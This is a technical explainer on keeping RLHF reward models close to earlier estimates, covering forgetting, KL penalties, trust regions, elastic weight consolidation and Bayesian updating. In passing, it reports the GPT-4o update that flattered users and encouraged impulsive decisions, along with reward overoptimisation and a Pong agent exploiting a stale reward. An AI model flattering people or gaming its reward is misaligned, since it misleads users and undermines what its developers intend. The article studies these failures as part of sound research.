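# Keeping learned reward and preference models close to their earlier estimates

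## What are a learned reward model and an anchor to earlier estimates?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a piece of behaviour, such as an answer to a question or a few seconds of a robot's movement, by how highly people would rate it. Developers build reward models because many goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A programmer could try to express either task as a formula over the robot's sensors, but the robot will often satisfy the formula without doing what the person wanted. They instead learned the formula from people's choices. Developers then use the learned reward to train a second model, the policy, which acts or answers.

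Developers often retrain a reward model as people's choices come in over months. A model fitted only to the newest batch can become less accurate on older ones, which is called forgetting. One remedy is an anchor, an earlier estimate of what people want that stays fixed during the update. The training procedure can then measure how far the model has moved from the anchor and limit that distance.

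### The feedback loop

The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In Christiano and colleagues' version, a policy played Atari games or moved a simulated robot, and a person watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. A reward model learned to predict those picks while the policy trained on the predicted reward. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to teach a simulated hopping robot to do backflips.

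With language models the same loop usually runs in rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write it out as an algorithm, which comes to this:

1. Sample: the current policy writes two answers to each prompt.
2. Compare: a person marks the better answer of each pair.
3. Fit: developers train the reward model on the comparisons.
4. Train the policy: reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its answers earn more reward.
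5. Repeat, with the new policy writing the answers.

The process repeats because training the policy changes what the reward model has to score. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the first comparisons cover answers from the initial model, which mostly deserve low rewards, so the reward model becomes unreliable on the better answers that an improved policy produces. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting comparisons only at the start of training. On Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

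So new data are needed, and researchers differ in what they do with the old data. Anthropic's researchers, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), mixed new comparisons with the existing ones and trained new preference models on the mixture. A preference model is a reward model that predicts which of two options a person prefers. In their Atari runs, Christiano and colleagues kept only the last 3,000 labels, out of 5,500 in the runs with human raters, so that new labels would carry enough weight. Commercial data also arrive in batches. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly batches, and notes that the data collection for Meta's Llama 2 model had 14 stages.

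### From choices to scores

A comparison only tells us that one answer beat another. To get scores out of comparisons, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring A to B depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference into a probability, which is one half when the difference is zero. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

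Training then adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the log loss, −log P(the choice the person made), averaged over all comparisons.

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 0.5. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is then σ(2.0 − 0.5) = σ(1.5), or about 0.82. The loss is −log 0.82, about 0.20, if the person chooses A, and −log 0.18, about 1.70, if the person chooses B (with natural logarithms, as everywhere below). The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference has size 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so it is about four and a half times as large when the choice contradicts the current estimate. A batch with many such choices can therefore change the reward model a lot.

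The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same prediction as 2.0 and 0.5, so two reward models can agree on every comparison even if their raw scores are very different. This set-up is also an idealisation of human judgement. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.82 above to about 0.79 and keeps every prediction at or below 0.95, however far apart the scores are.

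### Models that infer a goal

Some systems learn what people want from their actions rather than from comparisons. A goal-inference model observes what a person has done so far and outputs a probability distribution over the person's possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), for example, an assistant in the building game Minecraft watches a player start on a house and predicts which type of block belongs at each location.

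The output differs from a reward model's single score, but both learners are repeatedly updated on the latest data and can drift towards it. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the goal-predicting part of their network tended to overfit to the most recently seen houses.

### Measuring how far a prediction has moved

Keeping a model close to its earlier estimate requires some measure of closeness. For probabilities the standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

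KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence between two distributions P and Q is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. People often call it a "KL distance", but it isn't a true distance because swapping P and Q can change its value.

Take a yes/no prediction: will this person prefer A to B? The old model put the probability at 0.9 and the new one puts it at 0.5. Then:

KL(new ‖ old) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 ≈ 0.51

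KL(old ‖ new) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 ≈ 0.37

The first figure is larger because the new model gives a 50% chance to an outcome that the old model had nearly ruled out, and KL(new ‖ old) weights such changes heavily. If the old model had predicted 0.99, the move to 0.5 would give about 1.61 in the first direction and 0.64 in the second. The gap widens as the old prediction approaches certainty, because the first figure grows without limit while the second never exceeds log 2, about 0.69.

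For a move in the opposite direction, from 0.5 to 0.9, the two original figures swap. A penalty on KL(new ‖ old) is therefore larger when a confident prediction becomes unsure than when an unsure one becomes confident, and the reverse is true for a penalty on KL(old ‖ new). A description that says only that a method "uses a KL penalty" doesn't specify which of the two it uses.

### The anchored update

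An anchored update fits the new data and counts distance from the old model as a cost. In symbols, with θ for the model's adjustable numbers (its weights):

θ_new = the θ that minimises L_new(θ) + λ · D(θ, θ_old)

L_new is the loss on the new batch, which for a reward model is the log loss above. D measures distance from the anchor. It may compare weights, predictions or beliefs, and KL divergence is one option. The coefficient λ sets how much weight D gets relative to L_new. At λ = 0 the old model serves only as a starting point, and as λ grows the update shrinks towards zero.

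The trust-region version turns the cost into a hard limit:

θ_new = the θ that minimises L_new(θ), subject to D(θ, θ_old) ≤ δ

A toy case shows how a penalty and a trust region differ. A model makes a single prediction, the chance that people prefer A to B, and its old value is 0.9. In a new batch, people choose A only half the time. Without an anchor, the prediction moves to 0.5. With a penalty of λ times KL(old ‖ new), the best new value is a weighted average, (0.5 + 0.9λ) / (1 + λ), which is 0.70 for λ = 1 and 0.82 for λ = 4. Penalizing KL(new ‖ old) instead, with λ = 1, gives about 0.73, so the direction of the KL matters even in this simple case. A trust region that limits KL(old ‖ new) to δ = 0.05 stops the prediction at about 0.78.

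In a more extreme batch, where people choose A only 20% of the time, the penalty with λ = 1 lets the prediction fall to 0.55, while the trust region still stops it at 0.78. For any one batch, some λ gives the same prediction as the trust region, but that λ is about 2.3 for the first batch and 4.8 for the second, so no single λ works for both. A penalty allows a large change if the new evidence is strong enough, whereas a trust region limits the change until the next update. Which is better depends on whether a surprising batch reflects a real change in what people want or just poor labelling.

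Both forms exist in working systems. Laidlaw and colleagues store their network's first prediction for each situation and add a KL(new ‖ old) term to the training loss, which penalizes divergence of the current prediction from the stored one. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses a trust region in inverse reinforcement learning, where a system infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations instead of from comparisons. Its method searches for new reward parameters only within a region around the old ones.

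A related technique, orthogonal gradient descent, restricts the direction of a model's changes but not their size. *HPSv3++* (2026) uses it when extending a reward model for generated images to pictures from newer image generators, to keep the new training from disturbing the preferences the model had already learned.

### The other KL penalty

Readers who know RLHF will have met a KL penalty already, and it is almost certainly a different one. When developers train the policy, they usually don't maximise the learned reward alone. They maximise

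E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy in training and π_ref is a reference policy, most often the model as it stood before RLHF began. Lambert calls this the most popular way of restraining the optimisation, present in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

Holding the policy near its reference is meant to limit overoptimisation, which happens when training raises the learned reward past the point where true quality starts to fall. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard evidence, an earlier experiment in which Gao and colleagues used a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the learned reward kept rising while the gold reward peaked and then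 declined. Staying near the reference keeps the policy where the learned reward is still a fair guide to quality.

The policy's penalty limits what the policy does with a reward. An anchor on the reward model limits how the reward itself changes.

| | Anchor on the reward model | KL penalty on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Step of the loop | Fitting the reward model | Training the policy |
| What it holds back | The estimate of what people want | The answers the policy gives |
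| Point of comparison | An earlier reward model | A reference policy |
| Main danger it addresses | Forgetting earlier preferences | Overoptimisation |

A KL penalty on the policy and an anchor on the reward model cannot replace each other. For example, a reward model might learn from a first batch of comparisons that people dislike flattery, then be retrained on a second batch that covers only computer code. After retraining, it may score flattering answers too highly. A KL penalty would slow the policy's move towards flattery but would not correct those scores. An anchor would help preserve the reward model's earlier judgement of flattery. But if the reward model has also overrated long answers since the first round, the anchor will preserve that error too, and a policy without its own penalty can exploit it unchecked.

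Wang and colleagues similarly divide remedies for overoptimisation into those that constrain the policy and those that improve the learned reward. They grant that constraints can be useful, but object that they hide the question of what the policy should be optimising. Anchors act on the learned reward, but they don't necessarily improve it, because they preserve the earlier estimate's flaws as well as its strengths.

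The term "trust region" can cause the same confusion. It became familiar through Trust Region Policy Optimization, an algorithm that limits how far the policy may move in one step, and Chen and colleagues present their method as its counterpart for rewards. Christiano and colleagues used the policy algorithm for their robots but did not anchor their reward model. Lambert points out that two restraints may act on a language-model policy at once, a limit on the size of each step and a penalty on the policy's total distance from the reference.

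Reward models are regularised in this way much less often than policies. According to Lambert, most have no regularisation beyond the comparison loss. This is also true in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues. They train their policy under a KL penalty (β = 0.0001), but they restart the reward model from the same base model in every round and do nothing to keep its weights or predictions close to those of the previous one. When they also train it on only the latest batch and use only the newest reward model, earlier comparisons have no direct influence on the reward.

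## Why does training on recent data erase earlier preferences?

When developers train a reward model on a new batch, they adjust its weights to lower the loss on that batch, which doesn't include errors on older comparisons. The same weights produce the scores for both old and new answers, so a change that helps with the new comparisons can spoil predictions that the model used to get right. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites work on this problem in neural networks, known as "catastrophic forgetting", from as early as 1989.

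### A two-feature example

Suppose a reward model looks at only two features of an answer:

reward = w₁ · accuracy + w₂ · agreeableness

Earlier comparisons gave the weights w = (2, 0), meaning that people wanted accurate answers and didn't care whether an answer agreed with them. In a new batch, every winning answer was less accurate than the losing one by 0.5 and more agreeable by 1, perhaps because the raters were in a hurry or the questions were about matters of taste.

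For such a pair, the old weights give a score difference of 2 × (−0.5) + 0 × 1 = −1, so the predicted probability of the actual choice is σ(−1), or about 0.27. Each gradient step adds a multiple of the feature difference (−0.5, +1) to the weights. If t is the sum of those multiples, the weights become (2 − 0.5t, t) and the score difference becomes −1 + 1.25t. A predicted probability of 0.9 requires a score difference of about 2.20, which occurs at t ≈ 2.56, when the weights are roughly (0.72, 2.56).

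In an old pair, the answer people preferred was more accurate by 1 and less agreeable by 1. The pair's score difference was 2 and is now 0.72 − 2.56 = −1.84, so the predicted chance that people prefer that answer has dropped from 0.88 to 0.14.

| Preferred answer minus the other | Old weights (2, 0) | Trained until new pairs reach 0.9 | Trained until new pairs reach 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pair: accuracy −0.5, agreeableness +1 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
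| Old pair: accuracy +1, agreeableness −1 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Old pair: accuracy +1, agreeableness equal | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The first two rows of the table are compatible, so the new raters did not contradict the old ones there. Weights of about (8.4, 6.4) would give the new pair 0.90 and the first old pair 0.88, although they aren't ideal either, because they would make the model almost certain about pairs that differ only in accuracy. Gradient descent on the new batch doesn't reach these weights because it can only move the weights along the direction (−0.5, +1).

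How much an old prediction changes depends on how its features overlap with those of the new pairs. The old pair's score difference changes by t times the dot product of the two feature differences. Here the dot product is (+1)(−0.5) + (−1)(+1) = −1.5 and t is about 2.56, so the score difference falls by about 3.84, from 2 to −1.84.

If the new pairs differ only in some third feature, such as formatting, the sum is zero. Training then changes only the formatting weight, and the old pair stays at 0.88 however long training continues. If the sum is positive, training makes the model more confident in the old choice. Forgetting therefore requires a negative sum. In a neural network, gradients take the place of feature differences, at least for small steps. Most of the network's weights affect every score, so we can't assume the corresponding sum will be zero.

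*HPSv3++*, the reward model for generated images, computes this same product at each training step, using one gradient from new comparisons and another from old ones. If the product is negative, it subtracts the part of the new gradient that conflicts with the old one. After this training, accuracy on the older benchmark fell from 77.6% to 76.5%, while accuracy on two newer test sets rose from about 67% to 74.7% and 79.8%. Without a run of ordinary fine-tuning for comparison, we can't tell how much forgetting the subtraction prevented. The method also requires access to the old comparisons.

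### Can the new data alone predict forgetting?

In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, forgetting could be estimated without any old data. They fine-tuned language models, a robot policy and a small image classifier on new tasks and tested them on old ones. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured only on the new task. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the classifier and 71% in the language models. Supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning at the same level of new-task performance. Reward models learn by supervised training on fixed labels, so by analogy they may also be more prone to forgetting, though none of these experiments involved a reward model.

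A later paper on models that handle both images and text, *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), qualifies this result. In its experiments, models trained with reinforcement learning also forgot catastrophically. The paper attributes forgetting to changes in the model's behaviour on the earlier tasks, and finds that KL on the current task is a reasonable proxy for those changes only when the old and new tasks are similar enough. In the formatting example above, training might move the model's predictions on the new pairs from 0.5 to 0.9, a KL(old ‖ new) of 0.51, without changing its predictions on the old ones. A large change on new data is a warning sign, but finding out what the model has lost requires testing it on old comparisons.

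### The policy changes what people compare

In RLHF the new batch usually differs systematically from the old one because the policy has changed in between. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses how this affects a reward model fitted to the first policy's answers. Even with unlimited comparisons and policy training, the process may not reach the best policy. The paper describes this as covariate shift under misspecification. The answers to be scored come from a different range than the training answers, and no setting of the reward model's weights matches human judgement everywhere, so the best fit depends on which answers the model is fitted to.

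Refitting a reward model on a new range of answers can make it less accurate on the old range. Suppose people like answers best at about 300 words, and the reward model can only multiply length by a single weight. The first policy writes answers of 50 to 250 words, people prefer the longer ones, and the weight comes out positive. Training on that reward makes the policy write more. In the next round its answers run from 350 to 600 words, people prefer the shorter ones, and a model refitted to that batch alone gets a negative weight. It now scores a 50-word answer above a 250-word one, although people prefer the 250-word answer. More data from either round wouldn't help, because a straight line can't fit a preference that rises and then falls.

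A later batch can also be narrower than an earlier one. As reinforcement learning proceeds, an image generator's pictures grow more alike. *HPSv3++* reports that the spread of scores its predecessor, HPSv3, gave to such pictures shrank from 1.07 to 0.82. Similarly, if a language model becomes uniformly polite, people's choices between its answers give no evidence about how much they value politeness. In the two-feature model this would be harmless by itself, since a feature that doesn't vary receives no gradient. But if training on other features disturbs the politeness score, the batch contains no comparisons that would correct it. And if developers restart the reward model from a base model each round, as Wolf and colleagues did, a model trained only on the newest batch can't learn about politeness.

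Batches can also become narrow when people label at uneven rates. Christiano and colleagues found that on most Atari games, agents trained on human labels did as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of computer-generated labels. They list several possible reasons for the shortfall, including that contractors worked at uneven rates, which could concentrate labels on a small part of the game.

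### Batches without a dissenting vote

The Bradley–Terry loss adds another difficulty when people choose A over B every time, because the loss keeps falling as the score difference grows and has no minimum at any finite value. When they choose A nine times out of ten, the loss is lowest at a difference of 2.20, and training settles there. Butler and Whelan (2004), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, treat this as a known drawback of the model, since for some sets of results the best-fitting probabilities are exactly 0 or 1, which no finite scores can produce.

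Small batches are especially prone to this. If one rater in ten would dissent, five comparisons of the same pair will be unanimous 59% of the time, and fifty about 0.5% of the time.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show that a single comparison can badly distort a reward model. In their example, three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third once. If the first option wins that single comparison (probability 0.73), the fitted reward gap between the first and third goes to plus infinity. If the third wins (probability 0.27), the gap goes to minus infinity, and a policy trained on the result picks an option whose true reward is 0. They also prove that for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted model's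 loss on fresh data exceeds that of the true rewards by an arbitrarily large amount. The 0.09 is roughly the probability that the rare pair is compared exactly once (about 0.37) times the probability that the result is misleading (0.27).

This is overfitting, and it can happen within a single dataset. It causes forgetting when the runaway scores depend on weights that older judgements also use, as the last column of the table above shows. The new pairs in the example are unanimous, so nothing in the loss stops training at 0.9. By 0.99 the weights are about (−0.24, 4.48), and the model now scores answers lower for being accurate, although no rater asked for that.

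Real training runs end before any score reaches infinity, and developers restrain them in several ways. One is to stop early. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a reward model's loss on unseen comparisons got worse after a single pass through the data, and their own remedy gradually replaces the raters' labels with the model's predictions. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers caps the predictions but not the scores. They also added a penalty on large weights, tuned to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. But this kind of penalty pulls weights towards zero, so in the two-feature example it would shrink the old weight on accuracy as well as restrain the new weight on agreeableness. To preserve the earlier estimate, the penalty has to pull the weights towards (2, 0).

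According to *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), ordinary Bradley–Terry training drives preference probabilities to 1, and the paper's reward model prevents this by adding a KL term to the training objective.

### Forgetting in robot reward models

In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a trained reward model must learn a new preference from few comparisons. Their six simulated tasks involved three walking or running robots and a robot arm that pressed a button, pressed a button behind a wall or closed a drawer. For each task, they first trained a reward model on 500 to 20,000 comparisons. They then added a style preference, such as keeping the arm out of the left side of the workspace or carrying the body high, using 20 to 400 new comparisons.

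A program judged the clips and made errors about 10% of the time. It used the sum of the original reward and the style reward, so the new comparisons still carried some information about the original task. The forgetting is therefore more striking than if the new labels had been based on style alone.

They compared four ways of updating the reward model:

- Fine-tuning: train all the weights on the new comparisons.
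- SURF: an existing method that also trains on unlabelled clips, using the model's own predictions as labels where it is confident.
- Co-training: train on the old and new comparisons together.
- FLoRA: freeze the old weights and train a small correction to them.

Each updated reward model was then used to train a policy. The table gives each policy's average return over five runs on the original task and on the style preference. A higher return is better, so −5 is better than −22.

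| Task and number of new comparisons | Return | Fine-tuning | SURF | Co-training | FLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button-Press, 200 | Original | 210 | 738 | 1,035 | 1,044 |
| | Style | −22 | −21 | −5 | −13 |
| Walker, 100 | Original | 333 | 632 | 622 | 686 |
| | Style | 864 | 856 | 916 | 917 |
| Drawer-Close, 200 | Original | 2,971 | 3,506 | 2,432 | 3,576 |
| | Style | −18 | −126 | −29 | −94 |

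Fine-tuning had the lowest return on the original task in eleven of the twelve combinations of task and number of comparisons. It often did worse on the new style preference too, scoring below FLoRA in eight of the twelve. One exception was Drawer-Close with 200 comparisons, where FLoRA kept more of the old task but learned less of the new preference. Some of the differences are too small to mean much. On Button-Press, FLoRA scored 1,044 and co-training 1,035, with spreads of several hundred points, while fine-tuning was far below both at 210.

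FLoRA borrows its correction from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way of fine-tuning language models cheaply. For each hidden layer with weight matrix W₀, the adapted layer uses

W = W₀ + B·A

where B has only 16 columns and A only 16 rows. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, this means training 8,192 numbers instead of 65,536. B starts at zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the old one, and removing the correction restores the old model exactly. Nothing penalises a large correction, however. The method restricts the form of the change, and a separate scaling factor sets how much the correction counts. When Marta and colleagues raised that factor on the Cheetah task, the robot followed the new style more and earned less of the original reward.

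They also measured how far each updated reward function had moved from the original on Drawer-Close, using EPIC distance, which ignores differences that can't affect which policy is best. The distance was 0.327 for fine-tuning, 0.311 for co-training, 0.257 for SURF and 0.216 for FLoRA. Some movement is necessary, since the style was meant to change.

The loss was easy to see on real robots. Spot, a four-legged robot, had learned to follow a person and then received 100 comparisons favouring one side. With the fine-tuned reward model, it came within half a metre of its goal position in 10% of 20 trials, against 65% with FLoRA. SURF reached 75%, but Spot's built-in collision avoidance activated in 40% of those trials, compared with 10% for FLoRA. In the other test, an arm had to close a drawer slowly. No method closed it fully, but the arm pushed it in by 2.58 cm on average with FLoRA and by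 only 0.05 cm after fine-tuning, which was effectively a failure.

These results come from experiments with small networks, few comparisons and computer-generated labels. Marta and colleagues also warn that a low-rank correction may not be enough if the reward model has to change a lot.

### The GPT-4o episode

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the update made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The rollout finished on April 25, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. OpenAI gives its account of the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

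OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

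Here, one signal diluted another. This fault is related to forgetting but isn't forgetting in the strict sense, because it can happen without any reward model becoming less accurate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and the user-feedback signal scores it 2 points above. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.4 points lower than the frank one's. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.2 points higher, though neither signal's scores have changed. Anchoring the primary reward model to its earlier version would not have helped in such a case. The remedy is to change the weights or drop the new signal.

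The new model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy, so the fault escaped notice. A developer who checks an updated reward model only on new comparisons could miss a lost preference in the same way.

### Why not leave the reward model alone?

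A reward model that never changes can't forget, but it goes out of date. This happened to the Pong agent in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiment, where the reward model was trained only on early comparisons. As the policy's behaviour changed, the reward model turned out to have captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part led to strange behaviour. A shortage of labels wasn't the cause, since the Atari agents in this test had 5,000 labels, compared with 5,500 in the normal runs.

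Later work supports the same conclusion. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) compared a frozen reward model with one that was continually adapted to the current policy's answers. With the adapted model, the policy improved faster on the true reward and did better on a separate test set. *HPSv3++* compared image generators trained on the old and updated reward models. With the old model, the generator FLUX.1-dev's score for following instructions about objects and their arrangement rose to 0.89 after 200 steps, then fell to 0.83 by step 500, below its starting score. With the updated model, the score was 0.90 at step 500. For another generator, human judges preferred the pictures from the version trained on the updated model 77.5% of the time. The updated model also had a newer base network and a different design, so not all of this gain comes from fresher data.

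Christiano and colleagues compromised by collecting more labels early in training than later. In the robot tasks, they collected a quarter of the comparisons at the beginning, from a policy that moved at random, and then asked for fewer and fewer as training went on. They wanted a reward model that was good from the start and could still adapt when the policy reached new situations.

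## Why is a penalty on change a form of Bayesian updating?

Christiano and colleagues balanced old evidence against new by hand, through the timing of their labels. Bayes' rule is a general way to do this. It starts from a belief about what people want, expressed as a probability for each possible setting of the reward model's weights. It multiplies each probability by the chance that those weights gave to the new choices, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. An anchored update minimises a loss plus a penalty, and it gives the same answer as Bayes' rule if the penalty is the KL divergence from the old belief, with a coefficient of one.

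### The identity

Let p(θ) be the old belief about the weights θ, and let P(D | θ) be the probability that a reward model with weights θ gives to the choices in a new batch D. The updated belief, or posterior, is

p(θ | D) = p(θ) · P(D | θ) / Z, where Z = Σ p(θ) · P(D | θ)

Now set Bayes' rule aside and look for the belief q that minimises

J(q) = E_q[−log P(D | θ)] + KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the log loss on the new batch, summed over its comparisons and averaged over q's distribution of weights. The second is q's distance from the old belief.

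1. Write both terms as one sum: J(q) = Σ q(θ) [−log P(D | θ) + log q(θ) − log p(θ)].
2. Combine the logarithms: J(q) = Σ q(θ) log { q(θ) / [p(θ) · P(D | θ)] }.
3. By Bayes' rule, p(θ) · P(D | θ) equals Z · p(θ | D). Substituting this gives J(q) = KL(q ‖ posterior) − log Z.
4. Z doesn't depend on q, so J(q) is smallest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when q is the posterior.

For continuous weights, integrals replace the sums. *Generalized Variational Inference* (2019) says that Zellner rediscovered the result in statistics in 1988. Strzalecki (2024), in *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating*, interprets it as a compromise between staying close to the old belief and to the evidence.

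We can check the identity with a small example. Suppose people either like short answers and pick the shorter of two 80% of the time, or like long answers and pick the shorter 20% of the time. Under the old belief, the probability that people like short answers is 0.8. Then someone picks the longer answer.

| Probability that q gives to "short" | Expected loss | KL(q ‖ old) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
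| 0.8 (no change) | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 (Bayes' rule) | 0.92 | 0.22 | 1.14 |
| 0 (best fit to the new choice) | 0.22 | 1.61 | 1.83 |

Bayes' rule multiplies 0.8 by 0.2 and 0.2 by 0.8. Both products are 0.16, so the posterior splits evenly, and this split has the lowest total.

### One batch at a time

After a first batch D₁, the belief is proportional to p(θ) · P(D₁ | θ). Using this as the old belief for a second batch D₂ gives a posterior proportional to p(θ) · P(D₁ | θ) · P(D₂ | θ), the same as a single update on both batches. In the example above, a second choice of the longer answer lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.2, and updating on both choices together lowers it from 0.8 to 0.2. A developer could therefore delete each batch after using it without losing information, provided that the choices in different batches are independent given θ and that the developer carries forward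 the whole distribution, computed exactly.

*A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2013) derives the penalty from the requirement that updating in two steps always give the same result as updating in one. It proves that, within a broad family of divergences, only KL(q ‖ old) meets this requirement. With the reversed penalty, KL(old ‖ q), the probability of "short" in the example falls from 0.8 to 0.22 if the two choices come one after the other, but to 0.26 if they come together.

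### From beliefs to weights

Nobody can store a probability for every possible setting of a neural network's weights. A common shortcut is to approximate the old belief by a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the old weights. For a single weight with old centre μ_old and precision p_old, and new centre μ and precision p,

KL(new ‖ old) = ½ [p_old (μ − μ_old)² + p_old/p − 1 − log(p_old/p)]

Only the first term of the KL penalty depends on the new centre. So if a developer trains only the centre, the penalty becomes the squared distance between the new and old centres, multiplied by the old precision. Precision is the inverse of the variance and measures how tightly past data constrain the weight.

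Training on the old data ends at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero, so the loss nearby looks like a parabola. The Laplace approximation takes the second derivative of that parabola as the precision. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) sets out the derivation. In a Bradley–Terry model with a single weight w, a comparison with feature difference z adds σ(wz) · (1 − σ(wz)) · z² to the precision.

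### One weight, one contrary choice

Take a reward model with one feature and an old weight of 2. In a new comparison, answer A has one unit more of the feature than answer B, so the model gives A a probability of σ(2), or 0.88. The person picks B. With precision p, the anchored update minimises

log(1 + e^w) + (p/2)(w − 2)²

At w = 2 the first term has slope 0.881 and second derivative 0.105. A Newton step jumps to the minimum of the parabola that matches the objective at the starting point, which here gives

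w_new = 2 − 0.881 / (p + 0.105)

| Old precision | One Newton step | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.90 |
| 0 (no anchor) | −6.39 | minus infinity |

Each comparison of this kind adds about 0.105 to the precision, so a precision of 10 is equivalent to about 95 earlier comparisons and a precision of 1 to about ten. One dissenting choice barely moves an estimate that rests on 95 others, as it should. Without an anchor, the loss keeps decreasing however far the weight falls, which is the same problem that occurs with unanimous batches. The table also shows that a single Newton step approximates the exact answer well only when the anchor is fairly strong.

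### Elastic weight consolidation

A real network has many weights, and old data pin down some of them much more firmly than others. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which minimises

L_new(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ_old,i)²

F_i is the Fisher information for weight i, which estimates the curvature of the old task's loss using only first derivatives. "Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" compares the penalty to a spring that is stiffer for the weights that mattered most to the old task.

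The main test of EWC used images of handwritten digits, with each new task shuffling the pixels of every image in a different fixed way. Ordinary training on the second task ruined performance on the first. Penalizing changes to every weight equally preserved performance on the first task much better but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned a long series of tasks, and its error rate grew only modestly. In a second test, agents learned ten Atari games in turn, with each game's score capped at 1, roughly human level. Without EWC, the total score over all ten games stayed below 1. With EWC, agents learned to play several of the games.

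EWC treats each weight separately, which can discard useful information. In the two-feature example of the previous section, suppose all the old pairs differed by +1 in accuracy and −1 in agreeableness. Such pairs give information about the difference between the two weights but not about their overall level. A penalty that used the full table of second derivatives, including those for pairs of weights, would increase only when that difference changed. The model could then move from (2, 0) to (8.4, 6.4), the weights that suited both batches. EWC keeps only the diagonal of the table, so it anchors both weights equally and moves them along the same line as unanchored training, but less far.

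### Variational continual learning

EWC stores one value per weight plus an estimate of its precision. *Variational Continual Learning* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2017) follows the identity more closely. Its method, VCL, gives each weight its own Gaussian and trains both the centre and the width by minimising the expected loss on the new data plus KL(q_new ‖ q_old). The KL term has a coefficient of one, which doesn't need tuning.

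They compared VCL with EWC, with a diagonal Laplace method that keeps a single anchor, and with synaptic intelligence, which estimates each weight's importance during training. The other three methods had tuned coefficients. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over all tasks at the end of each sequence.

| Sequence of tasks | VCL | EWC | Diagonal Laplace | Synaptic intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
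| Digits with shuffled pixels, 10 tasks | 90 | 84 | 82 | 86 |
| Telling two digits apart, 5 tasks | 97.0 | 63.1 | 61.2 | 98.9 |
| Telling two letters apart, 5 tasks | 92.0 | 71 | 63 | 94 |

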